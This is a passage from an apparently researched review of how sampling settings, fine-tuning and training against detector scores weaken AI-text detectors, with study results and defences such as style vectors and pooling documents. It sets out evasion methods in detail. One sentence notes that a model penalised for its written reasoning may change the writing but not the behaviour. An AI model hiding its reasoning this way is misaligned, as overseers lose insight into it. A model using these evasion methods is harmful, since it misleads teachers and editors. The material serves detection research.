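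Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, also back-translated both human and machine texts from DetectRL, but Fast-DetectGPT separated them with an AUROC of 0.977. Shill and Nandi's two-sided figures for the same detector were between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on the scoring model. Chen and Khisti's back-translated sample may have been easier for reasons unrelated to translation, because Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was only about 0.7 on unaltered texts from the same collection. Shill and Nandi also found that a third of the texts labelled human in one of DetectRL's ready-made test sets were machine-generated, so they drew their own sample from the source files. It is unclear whether this mislabelling affected Chen and Khisti's sample.

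### Old generators

Shill and Nandi tested on two collections from 2024, RAID and DetectRL, which contain text from even older generators. RAID includes GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and DetectRL has GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2, Claude-instant and Llama-2-70B. All were long out of date by the time of the test, and Shill and Nandi warn that newer generators may shift the absolute numbers.

Detectors may perform much worse on text from newer models, even before anyone paraphrases it. Chen and Khisti tested detectors on unaltered text from more recent models, using a small scoring model, GPT-2 Large, for most of their tests. On GPT-4.1-mini, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.71 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.68. On GPT-5-Chat, they had 0.50 and 0.43. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, so paraphrasing could not make such a detector any less useful. Larger scoring models improved most of the detectors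 they tried, so these figures understate what a user with a larger scoring model could achieve.

Chen and Khisti think that text from strong models now has almost the same overall level of surprisal as human text, but that the order of surprising and predictable tokens still differs. Language models tend to follow a surprising token with a very predictable one. Their detector, SurpMark, scores how often a text moves between levels of surprisal in this way. It had an AUROC of 0.81 on GPT-5-Chat in its better configuration. Unlike the zero-shot detectors, it needs reference samples of human and machine writing.

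Even among the old generators in RAID, the choice of generator usually affected detection more than any edit did. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC was only 0.430 on text from MPT, an open model without chat training. That difference of 0.570 is about three times what Binoculars lost to synonym swaps. All nine detectors did best on text from a model that always chose its most probable next token, and worst on text from a model that chose tokens partly at random.

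## Changes in how a model samples its words

Decoding is the procedure that picks each token from a language model's probabilities, and whoever runs the model can choose it. The same model and prompt can therefore produce very predictable or very surprising text, and a detector that uses token probabilities may miss the surprising text even if it catches the predictable text.

### What each setting does

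Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so its output is highly predictable and tends to fall into loops. Plain sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.1 comes up one time in ten. Most other methods change the probabilities before the draw.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. It raises each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

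$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens, and near zero sampling becomes greedy, meaning the model almost always picks the most likely token. Temperatures above 1 shift probability towards unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the text, to keep the model from looping.

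Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1.5 these become about 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16. To a detector that scores the text with the original model, the expected surprisal is $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$, which rises from 0.80 to 0.99. The expected perplexity rises from about 2.2 to 2.7, although neither the model nor the task has changed. Other settings have these effects on the same three tokens:

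| Decoding | Probabilities used for the draw | Expected perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Top-p at 0.8 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 1.9 |
| Plain sampling | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.2 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.59, 0.25, 0.16 | 2.7 |
| Penalty that halves the weight of the first token | 0.54, 0.31, 0.15 | 2.8 |

The baselines in Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT correct for an unusual subject but not for a change in decoding. Both detectors compare the surprisal of the actual tokens with the expected surprisal of tokens drawn from a model's unaltered probabilities. In the example, the expected value is 0.80. At a temperature of 0.5 the actual tokens average 0.49, or 0.61 times the expected value, and at 1.5 they average 1.23 times the expected value. Human writing scores about 1 on Binoculars, so the text sampled at 0.5 would look machine-written,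 while the text sampled at 1.5 would score higher than human writing and pass as human. Real scores will differ because the scoring models are usually not the generator and because each unlikely token also changes the predictions that follow it.

### How much human writing the cut-offs exclude

Top-k and top-p sampling prevent a model from producing some tokens, including many that people use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news through five open models and counted the tokens that each model could not have produced under a given cut-off. A top-k of 10 excluded about 18% of the human tokens, and a top-k of 50 or a top-p of 0.9 excluded about 8%. The median human token ranked first or second among the model's predictions, but the mean rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally used a word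 from much further down the list.

The share of human tokens that fell outside a cut-off was also close to the share of probability it removed. Top-p at 0.9, for instance, kept 92% of the probability on average and excluded 8.8% of the human tokens. This suggests that a model sampling from its full distribution would use such tokens about as often as people do, so a detector that relies on their absence would have little to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a match in the totals doesn't establish that the model's probabilities are correct. A detector might still pick up differences in where the rare tokens occur.

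They also trained simple classifiers on two features, predictability and variety of vocabulary, using 1.86 million machine texts from 59 decoding configurations. The average AUROC was near 0.97, but it varied substantially with the configuration. They tested no temperatures above 1, and most of the other settings restricted the model to likely tokens, so the high average applies to more predictable machine text.

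### Greedy, sampled and penalised text

*RAID*, the 2024 benchmark, includes both greedy output and plain samples from every generator. For the open models it also includes a version of each with a repetition penalty. The study set every detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts and then measured the share of machine texts caught. These are the percentages for three open models without chat training, Mistral-7B, MPT-30B and GPT-2 XL:

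| Detector | Greedy | Greedy with penalty | Sampled | Sampled with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.9 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 0.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 97.8 | 56.1 | 79.7 | 0.6 |
| GLTR | 99.6 | 56.9 | 44.5 | 0.5 |
| RADAR (trained) | 91.8 | 63.8 | 48.3 | 31.8 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 98.5 | 43.0 | 67.2 | 53.4 |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT text | 53.3 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 1.7 |

In the last column, the three detectors based on token probabilities did far worse than chance. They flagged human writing about eight times as often as machine writing, because random draws combined with a penalty had made the machine text less predictable than most human text.

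Two of the trained detectors kept some of their ability, but the RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT answers lost nearly all of it, so training alone did not protect a detector. The RoBERTa model that did best had the advantage of training on text from GPT-2, one of the three generators in this comparison, and on a mix of greedy, truncated and fully random output. A detector trained on several kinds of decoding probably depends less on any one of them.

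Chat models were much easier to detect. For the three open chat models in RAID, Binoculars caught 99.9% of greedy texts and 99.7% of sampled ones. Chat training presumably concentrates probability on a few tokens, so even a random draw usually picks a likely one. The penalty still reduced Binoculars' rate for sampled chat text to 60.6%, while RADAR's rate fell from 85.6% to 66.4%.

In Shill and Nandi's test on RAID, the hardest texts to detect were likewise those sampled from older models without chat training. The AUROC of the average log-probability differed by 0.644 between the easiest and hardest combinations of generator and decoding, compared with 0.374 for RADAR. Shill and Nandi point out that a study limited to chat models would probably never include the generators on which its detector fails.

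Perplexity figures from RAID help explain why MPT was so hard to detect. Human texts had an average perplexity of 21.2 under GPT-2 XL and MPT's texts averaged 66.9, while most other generators were well below the human average. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI writing is bound to do badly on MPT.

### Thirty-seven ways to decode one model

RAID compared only a few sampling settings across many models. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested 37 settings on one small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. The study took 2,000 human texts and their prompts from RAID and had the model answer each prompt once per setting. One setting was plain sampling. The other 36 were six values each of temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, top-p, typical sampling (which prefers tokens of about average surprisal) and eta sampling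 (which sets a minimum probability that depends on the context).

They tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and a RoBERTa classifier of their own. Conditions for the two zero-shot detectors were as good as they could be, because the scoring models were the generator itself and its chat version. Nobody checking a text of unknown origin could count on that. A selection of the results follows, with the average perplexity of human text, 14.3, for comparison:

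| Decoding | Average perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Top-k, longest list tested | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Repetition penalty, mildest tested | 107.6 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

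Temperatures above 1 caused the largest drops, but even the mildest repetition penalty took Binoculars from a near-perfect score to 0.071. The perplexities are averages that a few very strange texts can inflate, so their order is more informative than their exact values.

Binoculars had an AUROC near zero on the penalised texts, which means it still separated them from human texts almost completely but gave the machine texts the higher scores. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to flag unusually high scores as well as low ones. That would catch text that scores far above the human range but miss text inside it. As the settings become looser, machine scores rise through the human range, and at some point the two overlap too much for any threshold to work. The longest top-k list, with an AUROC of 0.636, seems to be near that point. A second threshold would also flag people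 whose writing is unusually surprising. Neither threshold would have helped Fast-DetectGPT under the penalty, because its human and machine scores overlapped too much.

The trained classifier could do poorly on sampling settings it hadn't been trained on. After training only on temperatures above 1, it was right 52% of the time on texts from temperatures below 1, where guessing would give 50%. After training on top-p text, it was right 61% of the time on texts from temperatures above 1. Training on a mix of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on each, so varied training data can largely fix this weakness. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human texts in the test with news articles from a different source, the average accuracy of the classifier trained on the mix fell to 72%.

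A similar repair for the zero-shot detectors replaced the main scoring model's probabilities with an average over all 37 decoding methods. This helped slightly on the settings that were already easy. Binoculars went from 0.945 to 0.957 at a temperature of 0.9, but only from 0.020 to 0.034 at 1.1.

### What causes the drop

Dubois and colleagues looked for properties of the text that would predict the detectors' AUROC across the settings. The size of the decoding method's changes to the generator's probabilities predicted it poorly. The correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.53 depending on how they measured the changes, and the highest values meant that larger changes went with easier detection. Severe truncation, for instance, changes the probabilities a great deal but produces text that is very easy to detect. The best predictors were the entropy of the main scoring model's predictions, with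 correlations of −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT, and the disagreement between the two scoring models, with −0.85 and −0.90. The text's perplexity had weaker correlations of −0.46 and −0.61.

Their explanation is that high temperatures and repetition penalties produce text on which the two scoring models disagree, and that the detectors treat this disagreement as a sign of human writing. This is doubtful as a direct cause, because in the Binoculars formula more disagreement raises the cross-perplexity in the denominator, which lowers the ratio and makes the text look more machine-written. A simpler explanation is that strange text raises both the disagreement and the surprisal of the actual tokens, but raises the surprisal more.

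The case against perplexity is also weaker than those correlations imply. They measure how well a straight line fits, and perplexity ranged from below 3 to above 14,000, so a few extreme values dominate the fit. The study also reports rank correlations, which extreme values can't distort. These were −0.94 between perplexity and the performance of both detectors, close to the −0.98 and −0.97 for entropy. Across the settings, both detectors generally did worse on less predictable text, a dependence their baselines were supposed to remove.

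### Whether the text is still usable

High temperatures can ruin the text a model produces, so a detector's failure to flag that text may matter little. A sample abstract that Dubois and colleagues generated at a temperature of 1.2 begins as plausible English but soon turns into fragments of code and invented words, which a reader could reject without a detector.

The mildest repetition penalty's effect on quality is less clear. The study's sample abstract is readable, with complete sentences and a recognisable topic, though it contains an invented word and wanders off its subject. Dubois and colleagues judged quality by such samples and by measures of vocabulary. One measure was the average length of a stretch of text before its words become too repetitive. Human texts scored 95 and the mildly penalised texts scored 428. The higher score is clearly unnatural, but it doesn't show how readers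 would have rated the texts. RAID, by contrast, cites earlier work for the view that sampling with a repetition penalty often makes text sound more human.

The objection is weaker still at moderate settings. On three of the settings whose vocabulary was closest to that of human writing, Binoculars scored AUROCs of 0.77, 0.87 and 0.92, and Fast-DetectGPT scored between 0.78 and 0.84. Dubois and colleagues describe text in this range as fluent and coherent. The detectors scored higher on cautious settings, but those settings also made the text worse. At a temperature of 0.5, where Binoculars reached 0.993, the sample abstract repeats the same few sentences and even the prompt. Near-perfect scores on such output are weak evidence of how well a detector works on text that someone would want to use.

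It is uncertain how far these results carry over to larger models, because Llama-3.2-3B is small and the version that wrote the texts had no chat training. The RAID figures suggest that a chat model would tolerate plain sampling much better. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) tested a different kind of detector, a classifier that uses features of style. Its accuracy on text from Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 82.2% at a temperature of 0.3 to 79.5% at 1.0. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) likewise found that a learned detector did almost as well on temperatures missing from its training data as on familiar ones. Neither test went above a temperature of 1, so neither covers the range where Binoculars collapsed.

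### Newer models and closed ones

Decoding settings still affect how well detectors identify text from recent models. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) varied the sampling randomness of OLMo-3.1-32B, a much larger open model with chat training, and found that every detector it tested did worse on more random text. Chen and Khisti changed one setting at a time on stories by GPT-5-Chat. Average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.67 when they lowered the temperature and 0.57 when they used top-p sampling that cut off only the least likely tokens. Both scores are poor, and the second is close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

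*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote abstracts of scientific papers, and all the detectors scored them with GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Before any change in decoding, the average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.73, Fast-DetectGPT 0.82, Lastde 0.89 and Lastde++ 0.91. Lastde treats token probabilities as a time series, and Lastde++ adds a baseline like Fast-DetectGPT's.

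Guo and colleagues introduced two detectors, Uncertainty and Uncertainty++, which use only the positions where the actual token was least probable. At those positions, they combine the token's log-probability with the Rényi entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens. The reasoning is that common phrases look alike in human and machine writing, so including them in an average makes the two harder to tell apart. The two methods had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94 on the same abstracts.

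They then varied the temperature, top-p and a frequency penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. The older methods weakened noticeably as the frequency penalty increased, while the new ones stayed relatively stable. Averaged over the decoding settings, Uncertainty led Lastde by 0.075 and Uncertainty++ led Lastde++ by 0.116, up from 0.044 and 0.031 in the earlier comparison.

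Guo and colleagues attribute this stability to the shape of the distribution. They prove that dividing an unlikely token's probability by some factor lowers its log-probability by the logarithm of that factor, a drop with no limit, whereas the Rényi entropy can change only by a bounded amount. Intuitively, the entropy at a position depends on the predictions before the token appears, so choosing a less likely token there can affect the entropy only at later positions.

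Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much entropy contributes. On Reddit posts by twelve older models, removing entropy from Uncertainty++ reduced the average AUROC from 0.956 to 0.947, while removing the restriction to unlikely tokens reduced it to 0.889. The experiment didn't vary the decoding settings, so entropy may matter more when they change, but most of the stability could also come from focusing on unlikely tokens. *Triospect* (2026), which combines several kinds of measure, also improved on Fast-DetectGPT across most decoding strategies, so there is probably more than one way to reduce the dependence on average surprisal.

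Users of closed models control only some of these settings. According to *RAID*, only open models offer the standard repetition penalty, while commercial interfaces for developers offer slightly different frequency and presence penalties. OpenAI's presence penalty subtracts from a token's score, whereas the standard penalty divides it. Cohere, another AI company, had not documented how its version worked. *RAID* therefore has no penalised text from closed models. Chen and Khisti could change temperature and top-p on GPT-5-Chat but not top-k. Someone using an ordinary chat window usually gets the company's settings and can't change any of them.

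Having fewer sampling controls narrows the range of text a model can produce, but changes in sampling can still weaken detection. On the closed chat models in RAID, switching from greedy decoding to plain sampling lowered Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 96.0% to 74.1% and Binoculars' from 99.2% to 92.1%, both at a 5% false positive rate.

Sampling settings can change without any intent to evade a detector. A developer may add a repetition penalty because the model keeps looping, or raise the temperature because its stories are dull, and a company may change its defaults for its own reasons. Even researchers can lose track of the settings. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that their software's default options could cut off more tokens than the setting they had specified. Someone who receives a finished text knows even less. *Learn-to-Distance* notes that the temperature used to generate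 a text is typically unknown. A teacher or editor therefore can't tell whether a detector's published accuracy applies to the text in front of them.

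## Fine-tuned models and AI-text detectors

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's probabilities, whereas a decoding setting changes only how a program samples from them. Fine-tuning can affect detectors by accident, as when someone trains a model to write like a novelist, or by design, as when someone uses a detector's score as the training target.

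Either way, the text can become more surprising for two reasons. If the generator draws a token from the probabilities $p_i$ and the scoring model assigns the probabilities $q_i$, the expected surprisal is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term on the right is the generator's entropy, which grows as its probabilities become more spread out. The second is the disagreement between the two models, which is zero only if their probabilities match. Suppose the scoring model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a fine-tuned generator uses 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected surprisal is 1.37, of which 1.03 is entropy and 0.34 is disagreement. Tokens drawn from the scoring model's own probabilities would average only 0.80, so the text is about 1.7 times as surprising as expected under a baseline like that of Binoculars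 or Fast-DetectGPT. If the fine-tuned model were the scorer, the actual and expected values would both be 1.03.

### Chat training and the assistant style

Developers make chatbots by fine-tuning a base model, which simply continues a text, to give helpful, polished answers. Much of what commercial detectors recognise seems to come from this post-training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations of about the same length as the human original and filtered out base-model output that had degenerated. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another commercial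 detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

A machine wrote the text in both conditions, so these detectors respond mainly to an assistant's writing style rather than to machine authorship. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector tested that did not flag the post-trained text more often. Anand and colleagues discount that result because Fast-DetectGPT also flagged more human text than the better detectors did.

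If detectors depend on the assistant style, further training that replaces that style should make text harder to detect, even if the training isn't meant to evade detection.

### Training on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found a drop of this kind in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a study of whether AI imitations could compete with human authors in the book market. They asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, including 20 samples of the author's work. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author.

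Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from the prompted models and 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither flagged any human excerpts at the threshold used, although the paper says GPTZero had a higher false-positive rate than Pangram, which seems inconsistent with a rate of zero for both. The 30 fine-tuned models wrote only one excerpt each, so Pangram's 3% is presumably a single text, and its true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, still far below 97%.

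Fine-tuning also improved the prose, whereas a high sampling temperature often spoils it. When readers with creative writing training chose between an AI excerpt and a human one for quality, the odds of their choosing the AI excerpt were 0.13 with prompted models and 1.87 with fine-tuned ones. Part of the change seems to involve clichés. In the prompted excerpts, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high detection score and these readers' dislike. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces the marks of AI style rather than merely hiding them.

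The prompted models had plenty of information about each author's style, but their writing was still detectable. Given Anand and colleagues' results, the most likely explanation is that training on books replaced the assistant style, while instructions only added to it, though neither study tested this directly. All three models date from 2024, and detectors have also changed since then.

### When the scoring model doesn't match

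Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products, so their failures are weak evidence about perplexity itself. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested detectors, including zero-shot ones, on social media posts. They fine-tuned two GPT and two Llama models on ordinary tweets, without using a detector in training, and had the models write about contested topics such as Brexit and abortion. They compared the results with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022.

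Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.699 on tweets by the original GPT-4o and 0.495 on tweets by the version fine-tuned on the larger set. GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%. A RoBERTa classifier trained on each model's own output did best, but its accuracy still fell from 99.9% to 71.6%. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

For the Llama models, Dawkins and colleagues could also vary the scoring model in Fast-DetectGPT. Each Llama model had two fine-tuned versions, one trained on a small set of tweets and one on a larger set. The table gives the AUROC when the scorer was the generator itself, the model it started from, the other fine-tuned version, or GPT-2:

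| Generator | Itself | Starting model | Other version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, small set | 0.815 | 0.720 | 0.690 | 0.586 |
| Llama 1B, larger set | 0.772 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.555 |
| Llama 8B, small set | 0.810 | 0.722 | 0.738 | 0.666 |
| Llama 8B, larger set | 0.796 | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.592 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 had given an AUROC of about 0.85 for both Llama models, so fine-tuning removed most of its ability to detect their text. Detection held up much better when the fine-tuned models scored their own text. The AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.815 or 0.772 for the 1B model, and rose from 0.750 to about 0.80 for the 8B model. Most of the loss with GPT-2 therefore came from the mismatch between the generator and the scorer, not from the text becoming indistinguishable from human writing.

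This rarely helps in practice, because whoever fine-tunes a model usually keeps it private. As a substitute, the other version, trained on tweets from the same source, was an even worse scorer than the original model in three of the four rows. Texts longer than tweets might give better results.

Token probabilities may still contain enough information to detect a private model's text if a detector uses more than their average. In *PhantomHunter*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the lists of token probabilities that different models assign to text. A fine-tuned model's list resembled its base model's list more than those of unrelated models, a similarity they call a family trait. Their detector runs a text through several open base models and feeds the full lists to a classifier, which learns to recognise each family.

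The new detector was tested on models fine-tuned on a subject missing from its training data. On scientific abstracts, it had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text) of 0.962, compared with 0.667 for Fast-DetectGPT using GPT-Neo as its scoring model. Without the base models' probabilities, the new detector's score dropped to 0.811. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.953 when the fine-tuning used a lighter method that trains only a small number of added weights, so the harm to a zero-shot detector depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the data.

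The good results apply to three families of open models, all of which the detector had seen in training. The method needs each family's token probabilities, so it would be hard to apply to private versions of a closed model such as GPT-4o. The test on abstracts had only 208 human texts, too few to measure a low false-positive rate with much precision.

### The score as a training target

Evasion can be a side effect of fine-tuning, but a model can also be trained for it directly. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found that a language model trained on a detector's score could learn to evade that detector with little loss of fluency. The evasion also carried over to detectors not used in the training. The study used older models and detectors, but its reasoning doesn't depend on them.

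A detector scores any text automatically, so its score can serve as the reward when training a model. Developers choose the score because it correlates with authorship in ordinary writing, where nobody is trying to influence it. Training on the score breaks that correlation, because it favours any change that makes the text score as more human, even though a machine still wrote it. Similarly, when a developer penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to change the writing without changing the behaviour.

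Publishing a detector's formula and scoring models lets anyone compute the score as often as they like. A company can keep its detector private, but customers who submit texts and see the scores can still collect scored examples. Showing only a verdict would give them less information per text, which would probably slow them down but not stop them. Trained detectors also perform worse when training moves a model's style towards human writing, according to *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025).

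Rivera Soto and colleagues, whose results on paraphrasing appeared earlier, asked how much of a model's character such training removes. They trained three open chat models, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo, to do well against a chosen detector, and then scored their Reddit comments with that detector and several others. The average AUROCs were these:

| Training target | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Meaning detector | Style detector |
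|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Style detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered the AUROC of Binoculars just as much, although Binoculars was not used in the training. The two detectors rely on the same kind of comparison, so text that evades one will usually evade the other. In one example from the study, a comment by the original Mistral model had a perplexity of 19 under GPT-2 XL, while one by a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT had a perplexity of 67.

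Neither zero-shot detector worked well on these short comments even before the training. The training changed the model's text from somewhat too predictable to somewhat too surprising, so a detector that flagged surprising text instead of predictable text would have done as well as the original did before. But a user who doesn't know whether a model has had this training can't tell which kind of text to flag.

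### How the style detector works

The fine-tuning barely affected the style detector. The detector's main part is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, trained the network on Reddit comments by five million people. It learned to give similar vectors to comments that one person wrote at different times, and dissimilar vectors to comments by different people. People change the subject over months or years but keep many of their writing habits, so the network has to rely on those habits. This stage of training requires no machine-written text.

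To use it as a detector, someone collects $K$ texts known to come from a language model and computes one vector $m$ that represents them all. The score of a new text $x$ with vector $f(x)$ is the cosine similarity

$$s(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot m}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. A high score means that the text resembles the known machine samples in style. The method treats a language model as one more author, with habits that distinguish it from other authors.

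The habits are hard to name individually because they are spread across the whole vector. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues used much simpler features in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*. They found that models differ slightly from people in how often they use certain words and grammatical patterns. Simple classifiers could detect machine text from these frequencies when nobody was trying to evade detection.

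As in the paraphrasing tests, only the style detector and the meaning detector were given 100 sample texts from the original model. Rivera Soto and colleagues chose this setup to test whether the training had erased the original model's style. If it had, the new text would no longer resemble the old samples. But the gap between 0.96 and 0.35 is therefore a poor estimate of how much better a style detector would be for a teacher with one suspicious essay.

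The meaning detector, a control, also measures cosine similarity, but its vectors represent what a text is about. It scores low in the table, so having samples is not enough to explain the style detector's success. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) describes a known weakness of style vectors, which can pick up the topic along with the style because the topic often helps to identify the author. If the style detector had mainly been matching topics, the meaning detector should have scored closer to it.

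Rivera Soto and colleagues also tested the style detector with samples from a model other than the one that wrote the text. They measured AUROC only at false-positive rates of up to 1%. On text from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Nemo, the detector scored between 0.81 and 0.92 with samples from the model that wrote the text, and between 0.75 and 0.91 with samples from one of the other two. Chat models thus seem to share much of their style, so a user may not need to identify the exact source. The test covered only three fairly small models, two of them from the same family.

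It didn't cover models fine-tuned on an author's books, which would probably be harder to detect. Training against Fast-DetectGPT changes how predictable the text is but keeps most of the style, whereas training on a novelist's complete works is meant to change the style. Samples from ordinary GPT-4o might then be a poor guide to what the fine-tuned version writes.

### Why style is harder to remove than perplexity

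Training directly against the style detector lowered its AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.96. Rivera Soto and colleagues' explanation is that human styles vary too much to form one general style, so a model that learns only to look less like a machine has no particular author to move towards. There may also be a simpler reason. The training compared a model's outputs with one another and favoured the more human-looking ones, so if all of them had nearly the same style, there was little difference to learn from.

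Both explanations suggest that perplexity is easier to manipulate than the style vector. Perplexity is a single average, which synonym swaps alone can raise. The style vector measures many habits at once, so changing a few of them leaves the rest. Text that evades a perplexity detector may therefore still be easy to recognise from its style vector, even though both statistics are computed from the same words.

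Rewriting text can even make it harder for the style detector to spot but easier for Binoculars. TinyStyler, a program that rewrites text in a chosen person's style, lowered the style detector's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised that of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.92. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to imitate samples of an author's writing left the style detector's AUROC at 0.98, much as prompting failed to hide the style of the models that imitated novelists.

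### Pooling documents

Style can be removed, however. Rivera Soto and colleagues also built a rewriter designed to imitate particular people's styles while avoiding detection. On single documents, it defeated all nine detectors they tried, including three based on style. It also made the text far less predictable, raising the example comment's perplexity from 19 to 139.

Detection recovered when they averaged a detector's score over several documents from the same source. These are the results of the best detector on blog posts by the three newer models, again measured only at false-positive rates of up to 1%:

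| Documents averaged | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.868 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Blogs were the easiest case, probably because the rewriter had been trained on informal Reddit comments. With ten documents, the best detector reached only 0.676 on rewritten Reddit comments and 0.621 on Amazon reviews. These figures also overstate what a defender could achieve, because the study reports the best of nine detectors at each point, while a defender would have to pick one in advance.

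Pooling works because differences between individual documents tend to cancel out, while a consistent difference between two sources does not. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, averaging $N$ documents changes the AUROC to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_N = \Phi\left(\sqrt{N}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A nearly useless AUROC of 0.60 on one document becomes 0.79 with ten documents and 0.96 with fifty. The formula applies to any score, including perplexity, but it amplifies errors of direction too. At 0.35, the value for Fast-DetectGPT after a model had trained against it, ten documents would give 0.11, and the detector would confidently take machine text for human.

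The formula doesn't account for sources that mix unaided and AI-assisted documents. If a student wrote half of the documents unaided, the average difference is half as large, and a detector needs about four times as many documents to find it. In a test on 250 essays, detectors that pooled paragraphs could easily detect one way of applying the rewriter from three paragraphs. When the rewriter was applied another way, the best detector reached only 0.739 from five paragraphs.

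An evader can also choose which writing to submit. Rivera Soto and colleagues reply that many institutions already hold enough writing. Schools keep students' earlier work, conference organisers have several reviews by the same reviewer, and platforms store users' posts. They argue that schools in particular should judge a body of work rather than a single document, because a false accusation is so harmful to a student. The proposal does not help with a single job application or a post from a new account.

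*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about single documents. It tested how well leading language models could judge whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas and its prose. Their accuracy correlated with general capability at 0.94, and they seldom mistook fully human documents for AI. Pangram 4.1, a later version of the detector that missed text from the fine-tuned novelist models, caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents with a false-positive rate of 0.00%. By contrast, when Rivera Soto and colleagues asked the much smaller Qwen3-14B to pick out machine-written Reddit comments, its AUROC was 0.50, even on comments that nobody had rewritten.

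## Human writers flagged as machines, and the move to trained detectors

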